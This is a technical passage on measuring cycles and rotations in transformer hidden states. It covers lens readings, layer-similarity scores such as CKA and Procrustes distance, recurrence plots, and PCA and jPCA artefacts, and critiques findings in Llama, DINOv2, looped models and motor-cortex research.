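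Lu and colleagues' main question was whether the model calculates in two stages. From 2,000 problems, they selected 67 that the model answered correctly and in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 * 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. They tracked the ranks of both digits at R3 with the logit lens and at R4 with the coda lens. If the model calculated in two stages, the intermediate digit should rise towards the top rank before the final digit does.

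Both digits rose quickly during the first few passes. The paper states that the final digit consistently ranked ahead of the intermediate digit, but also that the two switched places around pass 6 in most examples, which is hard to reconcile. The switch could mean that the model revised its answer after finding the intermediate result. The comparison token was "the", which does not help much in deciding whether it did. By the eighth pass, the top five tokens at R4 were almost all digits, so the intermediate digit could have ranked well simply because the model expected a number. A digit that is not in the problem would have been a better comparison.

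They did not intervene on these states, but they tested whether more passes could replace written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without written steps, accuracy rose from 3.11% with 4 passes to 4.93% with 32 and did not improve beyond that. With written steps and 64 passes, it was 24.87% under strict marking. More passes did not make up for the missing steps, but this result does not show whether the digits changed places as part of a calculation.

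### One rotation, three output matrices

A state with three coordinates can reproduce the effect of the decoder. The first two coordinates rotate by 45 degrees per step, starting at 22.5 degrees, and the third stays at 1. The state's length never changes, so normalisation would only rescale the logits and can be left out.

Suppose the output matrix reads only the first coordinate, x₁, and the vocabulary has two tokens, "east" with logit x₁ and "west" with logit −x₁. Then suppose the matrix reads both rotating coordinates and the vocabulary has two more tokens, "north" with logit x₂ and "south" with logit −x₂.

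| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Top token, reading x₁ only | Probability of "east", reading x₁ only | Top token, reading both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.924 | 0.383 | east | 0.86 | east |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.924 | east | 0.68 | north |
| 2 | −0.383 | 0.924 | west | 0.32 | north |
| 3 | −0.924 | 0.383 | west | 0.14 | west |
| 4 | −0.924 | −0.383 | west | 0.14 | west |
| 5 | −0.383 | −0.924 | west | 0.32 | south |
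| 6 | 0.383 | −0.924 | east | 0.68 | south |
| 7 | 0.924 | −0.383 | east | 0.86 | east |

When the readout uses only one coordinate, the top token flips every four steps, although the state rotates by the same angle at each step. A state that only moved back and forth along the first axis would give exactly the same readings. The entropy is 0.57, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.57 bits over four steps and then repeats, so its period is four steps, while the state's is eight.

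When the output matrix uses both coordinates, the predictions cycle smoothly through all four tokens, in an order that shows the direction of rotation. The entropy now stays at 1.70 bits because the same four probabilities change places among the tokens. If the output matrix uses only the third coordinate, every quantity is constant and the predictions don't show the rotation.

Swapping the signs of "east" and "west" in the output matrix turns every rise in the reading into a fall, much like the opposite spikes in Huginn. A lens with a separate map for each layer can also hide a cycle or create a false one. If A_l turns the state back by the angle it has rotated so far, the reading is constant, and the same maps would produce a cycling reading from a state that doesn't move. In a looped model, fitting one map for each block and using it on every pass can reduce this risk.

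Few directions in a real model are completely invisible, because the output matrix has many more rows than the state has coordinates. But some directions may affect the logits too little to change any rank, and others shift all logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Later blocks can still use what is stored in these directions. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took a direction for tense and removed the part that their lens could express. They found that past-tense sentences still strongly activated the remainder, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. They also approximated each state by a sum of a few lens directions, typically no more than 25, which accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the states. Constant lens readings therefore leave most of the state's possible motion unexamined.

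### Checking an apparent reversal

The easiest check is to decode the same states with two lenses built in different ways and measure how often their top tokens agree at each layer, which shows where to trust them. In Sonnet 4.5, no two of the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses agreed much in the first third of the network, so a reversal there means little. All three agreed in the last few layers, as expected, because little computation remains and every lens's output is close to the model's own. The middle layers are harder to judge because one lens may be right even when the lenses disagree, as the Jacobian lens seems to have been about "Mars". Prompts with a known intermediate result can help show which lens is right.

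The margin between the competing tokens shows whether a flip is large enough to matter. If two tokens share all the probability and their logits go from 5.02 and 5.00 to 5.00 and 5.02, the top token changes but each probability moves by only one percentage point. Plotting the difference between the two logits is therefore more informative than plotting the top token. In a convincing alternation, that difference should cross zero by more than it varies between lenses trained on separate samples of text. Trimigno and colleagues used a margin to let a model stop early once its top token was far enough ahead. The model stopped early on about half of the tokens, and over 90% of those early predictions matched the final prediction.

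If the reversal survives both checks, testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues exchange the strengths of two tokens' lens directions in a state, leave the rest of the state unchanged, and let the model continue. If lens readings suggest that the model switched answers at some layer, reversing the switch there should change the later readings and the output accordingly. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one. In their tests on Sonnet 4.5, swaps changed the answer in 42 of 48 cases for facts about countries and in none of 48 for relations between numbers, but the intended answer often did appear when they doubled the strength.

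## Comparing layers by similarity

A lens reading depends on the decoder as well as the state. Similarity scores avoid the decoder by comparing the states directly. Scoring every pair of layers gives a square matrix, in which a cycle appears as regular stripes. However, each score ignores certain differences between states, and some ignore rotation, which is the most important motion to detect when searching for cycles.

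### Four scores

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance compare two vectors, such as one token's state at layers l and m, while CKA and Procrustes distance compare two sets of states, stored as matrices X and Y. The rows of X are the states at layer l of one token from each of n prompts, and the rows of Y are the same tokens' states at layer m. Each column of both matrices has its mean subtracted before the comparison.

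| Score | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | h(l)·h(m) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(m)‖) | The length of each state |
| Euclidean distance | ‖h(l) − h(m)‖ | Nothing |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F) | Any shift, rotation, reflection or overall rescaling of either set |
| Procrustes distance | min ‖X − YQ‖_F over all orthogonal Q | Any shift, rotation or reflection, and overall scale if X and Y are first divided by their norms |

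The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An orthogonal matrix is one that only rotates or reflects vectors.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. It measures how similar each pair of prompts is in each of two layers, then compares the two tables of similarities. For a layer with activations X, the table is XXᵀ, which holds the dot products between prompts. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long vector, and it runs from 0 to 1.

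Procrustes distance is the distance between X and Y after rotating Y to fit X as closely as possible. Its square is ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*, where the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions). If X and Y have Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance lies between 0 and 2 (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021).

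CKA gives more weight to the directions in which the prompts differ most. Suppose 90% of the variation in each layer lies along one direction on which the two layers agree, and the other 10% lies along a direction on which they are unrelated. CKA is then 0.99, which looks like near-perfect agreement, while the squared Procrustes distance is 0.2.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity score that ignores rotation because they were comparing networks trained from different starting weights, whose coordinates do not correspond. The layers of one transformer share a residual stream, so their coordinates do correspond. Because the stream has no privileged basis, it can be rotated, but only by the same rotation at every layer, which changes neither cosine similarity nor Euclidean distance. CKA and Procrustes distance also ignore rotations that differ between layers, even though these would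 change the outputs of the model's later blocks.

Other scores, such as canonical correlation analysis, do not change under any invertible linear map of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score gives the same result for all representations with at least as many coordinates as data points. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, every pair of layers would get the same score whether or not the states cycled. CKA avoids this problem, though it can still be high by chance when there are few prompts.

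### A quarter turn at every layer

Suppose three prompts have the states (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every layer rotates all three by 90 degrees. The table shows the first prompt's state at each layer and compares each layer with layer 0.

| Layer | State | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2.83 | 1 | 0 |
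| 2 | (−2, 0) | −1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, −2) | 0 | 2.83 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cosine would be the same for the other two prompts. CKA stays at 1 because the dot products between prompts do not change. At layer 1 the states are (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the three dot products are still −2, −2 and 0. In general, if Y = XQ with Q orthogonal, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Linear CKA therefore cannot detect a rigid rotation, and these layers would appear to do nothing in a matrix of CKA scores.

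Cosine similarity reveals the period of four layers. Its values of 0 and −1 come from a change in the coordinates that hold the information. The model has not replaced or reversed the content of its state, and the three prompts are as easy to tell apart as before. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that Procrustes distance, after suitable normalisation, limits how much linear readouts of two sets of activations can differ on average. In the example, a decoder fitted separately to each layer would work equally well at all of them, but a linear decoder fitted at layer 0 and applied unchanged at layer 2 would reverse the sign of every reading.

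Computing both kinds of score is therefore useful. A cosine that swings while CKA stays high suggests a rotation common to all prompts. CKA does change when the arrangement of the prompts changes. If a layer set the first coordinate of all three states to zero, CKA with layer 0 would fall to 0.32, and it would return to 1 if the next layer restored that coordinate.

In a real model, the rotation may involve only a small part of the state. If 90% of the squared length stays fixed and 10% rotates, the cosine goes 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 1 over one full turn. Subtracting a prompt's mean state over all layers removes the fixed part if the recording covers whole turns. But it can also make a straight drift look like half a turn, because it places the early and late states on opposite sides of zero.

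### Similarity matrices and recurrence plots

To compare all pairs of layers, put the score for layers l and m in row l and column m of a matrix. A recurrence plot, which *Cross Recurrence Plot Based Synchronization of Time Series* traces to work by Eckmann and colleagues in 1987, reduces each entry to yes or no:

R(l, m) = 1 if d(h(l), h(m)) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here d is a distance, often Euclidean, and ε is a threshold. If each state is divided by its length, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2·cosine, so a cosine of at least 0.95 corresponds to a distance of at most 0.32.

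With a small ε, eight layers of the quarter-turn example give this plot, with a filled square wherever R = 1:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | ■ | · | · | · | ■ | · | · | · |
| **1** | · | ■ | · | · | · | ■ | · | · |
| **2** | · | · | ■ | · | · | · | ■ | · |
| **3** | · | · | · | ■ | · | · | · | ■ |
| **4** | ■ | · | · | · | ■ | · | · | · |
| **5** | · | ■ | · | · | · | ■ | · | · |
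| **6** | · | · | ■ | · | · | · | ■ | · |
| **7** | · | · | · | ■ | · | · | · | ■ |

The main diagonal is always full because each state matches itself. If states k steps apart match throughout the series, their matches form a stripe parallel to the diagonal at distance k, with further stripes at 2k, 3k and so on. The stripes get shorter towards the corners. With 32 states and a period of 8, the stripes on each side of the diagonal contain 24, 16 and 8 cells.

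A plot that fades with distance from the diagonal indicates drift, and solid areas show that the state stayed the same for a while (*Cross Recurrence Plot Based Synchronization of Time Series*). Random series also produce some diagonal lines (*Analytical description of Recurrence Plots of white noise and chaotic processes*), so a few short ones prove little.

Neighbouring layers of a transformer usually have similar states, which puts a broad band around the diagonal. A stripe is evidence of a cycle only if there is a gap between it and that band. To check this with numbers, average the score along each diagonal:

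C(p) = mean of cos(x(t), x(t+p)) over all t.

A cycle with period k produces a peak at p = k, with lower values on both sides.

Cosine and Euclidean plots can also legitimately differ, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the state vectors and Euclidean distance does not. The damped spiral introduced earlier turns by 45 degrees and shrinks by 10% at each step. Its cosine plot shows the rotation as complete stripes at distances 8, 16 and 24. In its Euclidean plot with ε = 0.3, the stripe at distance 8 is missing its first seven cells, and from step 17 onwards every cell is full because all the states have shrunk close to the origin.

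In a looped model, a cyclic fixed point also produces stripes in the similarity matrix, spaced by the number of layers in the loop, unless the matrix includes only one layer from each pass.

### A four-state cycle in a parity model

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of comparison to a small looped model that computes parity, which is whether a string of binary digits has an odd or even number of ones. The model loops a single block, with input injection. For a string of n digits, the answer comes from the state at the "=" token after pass n. The model trained on strings of up to 21 digits and got every 40-digit test string right.

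The researchers first saw signs of a cycle in a measure of how much the training examples influenced each pass. This measure rose and fell every four passes on the alternating string 0101…. The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one had the same period. The researchers then recorded the state at the "=" token over 42 passes with a 40-digit alternating string. States four passes apart had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.95.

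That figure alone would also fit a state that hardly changes, but the sequence of states rules this out. When a clustering algorithm sorted the states into four groups, successive states fell into different groups in a fixed order, except for a brief stay in one group at the start. A state that hardly changed would have stayed in the same group for many passes.

The groups also carried information about the answer. Kaissis and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigned "odd" or "even" to each group. They filled in the table using 256 alternating strings. It was right on all the other alternating strings they tried and on about 93% of the 40-digit test strings, where guessing would give about 50%.

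The period may come from the string. After each digit of 0, 1, 0, 1, the count of ones so far is even, odd, odd, even, so the current digit and the parity together take four different values before repeating. If the model processes one digit per pass, its state would cycle through four values on this string, alternate between two on a string of ones, and stay constant on a string of zeros. Running the model on those last two strings would be a simple test. The experiment did not push the state off its path, so it does not show whether the cycle is attracting.

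### Growth that looks like convergence

Because cosine similarity ignores length, a growing state can seem to settle while it is still moving. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. After l layers the state has length √l, and for l < m the cosine between two states is

cos(h(l), h(m)) = √(l/m).

The cosine similarity between layers 1 and 2 is 0.71. Between layers 31 and 32, it is 0.98, although the state moves just as far. The same effect can create a block in the similarity matrix. Layers 1 and 9 have a cosine similarity of 0.33, while layers 24 and 32, also eight apart, have a similarity of 0.87.

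Blayney and colleagues observed this in looped models with 12 layers and random, untrained weights. One version normalised only the input of each sublayer and had no input injection. Its state grew without limit, so each update became small compared with what was already there. The cosine between the first layer's state and its state at a late pass was high, but the model had not reached a fixed point. (Among the trained models they studied, they used Euclidean distance instead, and found that one kept drifting.)

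Plotting the step length ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖ next to the cosine shows the problem. The step length falls to zero if the state settles, but in the example above it stays at 1. Comparing every state with a late reference state is less reliable, even with Euclidean distance, because the distance always falls to zero at the reference. The reference should therefore come well after the passes of interest.

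### Reusable blocks in vision transformers

Similarity matrices of ordinary transformers often contain a few square blocks along the diagonal, each covering several consecutive layers. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports these blocks in a range of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. It also tests whether the layers in a block perform the same operation. Similar states are not enough to show this, because different computations can produce similar states, and each layer's output in a residual network contains its input.

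Their hypothesis is that a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, can replace all the layers of a trained model and reproduce its state at every depth. To test it, they built replacements for a 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model:

1. They computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of layers on 10,000 images. An algorithm then divided the layers into consecutive groups with the highest average similarity inside each group. With two groups, it chose layers 1–7 and 8–12, and with three, layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.
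2. They trained one new block for each group to reproduce the original state after every layer in that group. At first, the block practised both on the original model's states and on its own previous outputs, and later only on its own outputs.
3. They joined the blocks and trained the whole chain on its own outputs.

Practice on its own outputs was essential. A version trained only to predict each state from the original model's previous state reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, because small errors accumulated once it ran by itself. The full procedure gave these results, with simple linear readouts fitted for each task:

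| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth estimation error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two repeated blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three repeated blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Four repeated blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Original, 12 separate blocks | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Smaller DINOv2 model | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

Two blocks recover 96% of the original's classification accuracy, and three recover 98%. The replacements lose more on segmentation and depth estimation, which require detail about every part of the image. Even four blocks do worse than the smaller DINOv2 model on these tasks.

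The good fit shows that a short program can imitate the original model closely, but not that the original layers already share operations. Evidence on whether they do is mixed. In DINOv2, replacing a layer with another from the same group preserved accuracy, while using one from a different group destroyed it. In a smaller experiment, groups chosen by similarity also tended to produce better replacements than random groups.

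However, Jacobs and colleagues found that untrained vision transformers were easier to imitate with repeated blocks than trained ones. An untrained network has not learned any operation to reuse, so part of the fit must come from the architecture, as they acknowledge. Their repeated blocks also receive the layer number and use it to rescale their outputs, so a block does not apply exactly the same map each time. This rescaling raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% at one stage of development.

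Even perfect reuse would not imply that the state cycles. In the earlier example of drift, the same operation repeats but the state never returns. The state can also cycle without reuse, as in the square, which came from four different operations. The two-block replacement runs one block seven times and then the other five times, so its sequence of operations does not cycle either.

The states themselves appear to settle. Jacobs and colleagues divided each state by its length, since the states grow with depth, and found that the directions gradually approached that of the final state. Growth alone can produce some of this convergence, as the example with right-angled updates shows. But Jacobs and colleagues also fitted a single linear map to the series of normalised states, and its eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle, mostly near the positive real axis. In the notation of the rotation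 example, r is slightly below 1 and ω is mostly close to 0, which means slow decay with little rotation.

*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) takes reuse further by applying a vision transformer's only block at every step. A true cycle is possible in that model, and one can look for it by comparing states from successive steps.

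## Plotting trajectories and counting rotations

A similarity matrix shows which layers have similar states but not the path the state takes between them. Plotting the states in layer order shows that path, and a cycle should appear as a loop. Each state has thousands of coordinates, so the researcher first has to reduce them to two or three, and the usual methods can make random motion look like smooth curves and loops.

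### Projecting a path with PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the recorded states differ most. It has three steps:

1. Store the states as the rows of a matrix X and subtract each column's mean.
2. Factorise the result as X = UΣVᵀ, the singular value decomposition. The columns of V are the components, ordered by how much the states vary along them.
3. Multiply X by the first two columns of V, which gives two numbers per state, and join the points in order.

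Component k accounts for a share σ_k² / Σσ_j² of the total variance, where the σ are the entries on the diagonal of Σ.

A projection can shorten the distance between two states but never lengthen it. States that are far apart on the plot are therefore far apart in the full activation space, but those that coincide on the plot may not be close there. A loop on a PCA plot needs checking against distances in the full space, for example with the ratio R introduced earlier.

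Fernando and Guitchounts fitted one PCA to activations from all the prompts and layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so their components mix differences between prompts with movement across layers. Fitting a separate PCA to each prompt isolates the movement, but then the axes differ from prompt to prompt. In their shared PCA, the mean path was curved. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each state to two numbers. That path also curved, then straightened, with longer and longer steps.

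### Speed and curvature

Other measures need no projection. In addition to the velocity and acceleration described earlier, Damirchi and colleagues define a path's arc length, which is the sum of its step lengths, and two kinds of curvature. With Δ(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) for the step at layer l, these are

directional curvature = Δ(l)·Δ(l−1) / (‖Δ(l)‖ ‖Δ(l−1)‖)

kinematic curvature = ‖Δ(l) − Δ(l−1)‖ / ‖Δ(l)‖².

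The first measure is the cosine of the angle between successive steps. A higher cosine means a straighter path, although the paper describes higher values as more abrupt turns. The second measure, kinematic curvature, equals 1/r for evenly spaced points on a circle of radius r. It can also be positive on a straight line, because it includes changes of speed. For example, it is 0.25 if a state takes a step of length 1 and then one of length 2 in the same direction. This matters in Llama 3.1 8B, where Fernando and Guitchounts found that steps grew longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the network.

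Curvature alone cannot show whether a path comes back, as four short paths with steps of length 1 illustrate.

| Path of four steps | Cosine between successive steps | Arc length | Distance from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Each step at right angles to all earlier ones | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Square | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Back and forth | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The second and third paths have the same speed and curvature throughout, although only the square returns to its start.

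### Phase portraits

A phase portrait plots a quantity against its rate of change. If a coordinate follows a cosine wave, its rate of change is a sine wave a quarter of a cycle out of step, and the two trace an ellipse. The curve spirals inwards if the oscillation is damped and outwards if it grows.

The path runs clockwise because the plot has the value on the horizontal axis and its rate of change on the vertical axis. The point moves right when it is above the horizontal axis, where the value is rising, and left when it is below, where the value is falling. Any quantity that rises and falls will therefore circle clockwise, whether or not it has a regular period, so we can't learn anything about the network from many coordinates circling in the same direction.

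### Ten rotations in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts drew a phase portrait for each of the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the interleaved series of 64 sublayer states described earlier, at the last token. To count rotations, they took the angle θ(l) of the arrow from each point of the portrait to the next and added up the changes:

rotations = (1/2π) · Σ (θ(l+1) − θ(l)),

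after correcting for the jump in angle at half a turn. Turns in opposite directions cancel in this sum.

The mean was 10.74 rotations. When they shuffled the order of the layers 1,000 times for each coordinate, the mean was about zero. They interpret the portraits as unstable periodic orbits, which repeat exactly but which nearby states move away from. They acknowledge that most of the paths were not particularly smooth. The rotations often grew larger with depth and often had several centres, whereas a periodic orbit would retrace one loop.

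The count measures how often a value changes direction. On a smooth curve, the arrow points straight down when the value is at a peak and straight up when it is in a trough. Between a peak and the next trough the value is falling, so the arrow must turn from down to up through the left, half a turn clockwise. As the value rises to the next peak, the arrow turns back to down through the right, another half turn clockwise. Each turning point therefore adds half a rotation in the same direction, however unevenly the turning points are spaced, so 10.74 rotations correspond to about 21 turning points. A random walk that is equally likely to step up or down has about 31 turning points in 64 values, because each of the 62 interior values has a one-half probability of being a turning point.

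This rule is only approximate for a series as coarse as 64 sublayers. If a value reverses at every sample, the arrow makes exactly half a turn each time, and the formula does not determine the direction. Other sharp reversals count as turns in the wrong direction and cancel some of the right ones. The average count for a random walk can be calculated from the formula, assuming normally distributed steps and a gradient equal to half the difference between the next and previous values. Each change of angle then averages about 64 degrees clockwise, and 62 such changes make about 11 rotations. The table gives the same calculation for other series, with clockwise turns as positive. None of these figures come from the paper.

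| Series of 64 values | Turning points | Rotations by the smooth-curve rule | Average rotations from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave with a period of 8 samples | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Symmetric random walk | 31 | 15.5 | 11 |
| Independent random values | 41 | 20.7 | 15 |

A coordinate following a random walk would thus produce almost exactly the count reported for Llama. Other ways of estimating the gradient would change the random walk's average somewhat, and the paper does not specify its method.

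The last row of the table also raises a question about the shuffled control. Shuffling the layers puts a coordinate's values in random order, which should produce more turning points and more rotations, yet the control gave almost none. Fernando and Guitchounts probably did not recompute the gradient after shuffling, though they do not say. If each value keeps its old gradient, every shuffled path is as likely as its reverse, which has the opposite count, so the average is zero for any coordinate. If they had recomputed the gradients, reversing the order would also have reversed the sign of every gradient, and the path would still have turned clockwise. The control therefore shows that values and their gradients are linked, which is true by definition.

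The rotation count still supports part of Fernando and Guitchounts's original claim, that coordinates do more than grow steadily with depth, since a steady rise would give no rotations. But it doesn't show that the reversals are regular. If each rotation were one cycle, the average period would be about six sublayers, or three blocks. Measuring the gaps between successive turning points could test for such a period. The gaps would be nearly equal in a steady oscillation, while half of them would be a single step in a symmetric random walk. Repeating the analysis with one recording point per block would show whether the reversals come from the alternation of attention and MLP sublayers.

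### Sinusoids from random walks

PCA can produce oscillations from paths that contain none. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives what PCA does to a random walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The paper is about how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any path.

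In a high-dimensional space, independent random steps are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose each has length 1. The states after s and t steps, with s smaller than t, have their first s steps in common, and the remaining steps contribute almost nothing to their dot product, which is therefore close to s. PCA depends only on these dot products, so every such walk gives nearly the same picture. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that, for a long walk of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

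cos(πkt/n)

and that component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

| Component | Cycles over the whole path | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% |

The first two components hold 76% of the variance, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the motion is simple and low-dimensional. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The second and third form a Lissajous curve (a curve with a sinusoid on each axis) that crosses itself at the points one sixth and five sixths of the way along the path. In a walk of 32 steps, the two states at this crossing are about 21 steps apart and differ by 4.6 step lengths in the full space. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

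PCA also gives these sinusoids when the path is not random. In the earlier example, each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream, so the state moves further from its start at every layer. The dot products are still exactly the same as in the formula's derivation. The curved mean path in Llama is therefore weak evidence of special dynamics, although a PCA fitted to many prompts at once may not follow the formula exactly.

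Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks with added forces. If all steps share a constant drift, the first component of a long walk follows the drift and the rest behave like those of an ordinary random walk. If each step also pulls the state back towards the origin by a fraction α of its distance, the components are still sinusoids, but a stronger pull spreads the variance more evenly among them. In many dimensions, such a state moves out to a distance of 1/√(α(2−α)) step lengths from the origin, which is about 2.3 for α = 0.1, and wanders around a sphere of that radius.

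Smoothness can have a similar effect. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which shows that PCA gives oscillating components for signals that are smooth or that are shifted copies of one another. An example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how this happens with shifts. Suppose every neuron produces the same bell-shaped response z(t), but at a slightly different time. For a small shift τ, the response is approximately

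z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ·z′(t).

The responses are then mixtures of a bump and its rate of change. The rate of change is positive and then negative, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. Plotting it against the bump gives a phase portrait that starts near zero, makes a loop and returns to zero. The same loop would appear in a transformer if many coordinates rose and fell once, at slightly different depths.

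### Fitting a rotation with jPCA

Instead of looking for loops by eye, one can fit a rotation to the data. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, did so with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys, using a method called jPCA. It works as follows:

1. Average each neuron's activity over repetitions of the same movement, then subtract its mean over all the different movements.
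2. Reduce the result to its first six principal components, x(t).
3. Estimate the rate of change ẋ(t) and find the matrix M that best predicts it through ẋ = M·x, with the constraint Mᵀ = −M.
4. Plot the data in the plane of the fastest rotation.

A matrix that satisfies the constraint is called skew-symmetric. Its eigenvalues are zero or come in imaginary pairs ±iω, so it moves every state at right angles to its current position. It can describe rotation but not growth or decay.

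The fit can return only rotations, so finding one is weak evidence of rotation unless it fits the data well. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* measures the fit with R², the share of the variation in ẋ that a map explains. It divides the R² of the skew-symmetric map by the R² of the best unconstrained linear map. A ratio near 1 means rotation explains the motion about as well as any linear map could.

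Coarse sampling affects this ratio too. Suppose a state rotates by 45 degrees per layer. If the rate of change is the difference between each state and the next, the skew-symmetric map explains only 85% of the rate's squared length, even though the motion is a perfect rotation. Using half the difference between the next state and the previous one raises the figure to 100%, but gives an ω of 0.707 radians per layer instead of the true 0.785.

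A high ratio does not rule out a random walk either. If x(t) consists of the sinusoids from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula, the best linear map is skew-symmetric even without that constraint, so the ratio is exactly 1 for any number of components. But with two components, the map explains only 45% of the squared rate of change, and its rotation completes only 0.42 of a turn over the whole path. Reporting R² and the number of completed turns alongside the ratio would expose this case. With six components, the later ones complete up to three cycles, so a plot of the fastest plane can still be misleading. This calculation applies to a single path, such as one prompt's path or the mean over prompts, without the subtraction in step 1.

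### The dispute over rotations in motor cortex

Churchland and colleagues took the rotations as evidence that motor cortex acts as a dynamical system, in which current activity generates the activity that follows. Most earlier theories held that its neurons represent features of the movement, such as direction. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham tested whether the rotations could be a by-product of simpler statistics. They generated artificial recordings with the same correlations across time, neurons and movements, and found stronger rotational structure in the real data.

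Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) offered a different explanation in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*. They reanalysed the published recordings of 218 neurons during 108 variants of a reaching movement and sorted the neurons by when their activity peaked. The neurons peaked one after another, in roughly the same order in every variant. Such a sequence is enough to make the combined state rotate, just as a sine and a cosine plotted against each other make a circle.

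They then simulated 218 neurons that shared only a fixed firing sequence with motor cortex. Each neuron had a bell-shaped response of random height that came 1 millisecond after the previous neuron's. With its default settings, jPCA returned noise, because the responses were so similar in all 108 conditions that subtracting the mean across conditions removed most of the signal. When the whole sequence began later in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circles. When all neurons peaked at the same time, it returned no circles, even if the responses began later in half of the conditions.

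Dyer and Kording cite this work as showing that jPCA finds rotations that do not exist. But the circles appeared in the simulations only when there was a real sequence, which supports the narrower claim that the circles do not show why the neurons fire in that order. Elsayed and Cunningham's result may also stand, because a consistent sequence could be more than the simpler statistics predict without revealing its cause.

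Researchers still disagree about what causes the rotations. Lebedev and colleagues note that Michaels and colleagues also found rotations in simulated sequences but drew the opposite conclusion about the value of jPCA. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) attributes the rotations to waves of activity passing through the neurons. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in motor and somatosensory cortex while monkeys corrected their posture after a push. In that account, signals from the body could help produce the rotations, so motor cortex need not generate them alone.

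The objection about sequences applies especially to transformers, because their blocks always run in the same order with the same weights. Suppose block 5 writes mainly to one direction of the stream, block 10 to a second and block 15 to a third, and later blocks erase what each has written. Every prompt would then produce the same sequence, and jPCA could display it as part of a circle. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* looked for rotations that were consistent across movements as a sign of underlying dynamics. In a transformer, consistency across prompts is much weaker evidence, because the fixed order of the blocks can produce it. Subtracting the mean over prompts removes such a shared sequence but can also remove a real oscillation, so jPCA is worth running both with and without that step.

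### What speed and direction leave out

Two papers from 2026 tested how well the shape of a path indicates whether a model's answer is correct. Both show how much information simple path measurements lose, though neither looked for cycles.

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi and colleagues first tried to identify correct answers to multiple-choice questions from velocity, acceleration, curvature and similar measures. Velocity worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own choices across datasets. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent. Using only the last token, or averaging over tokens, made them worse.

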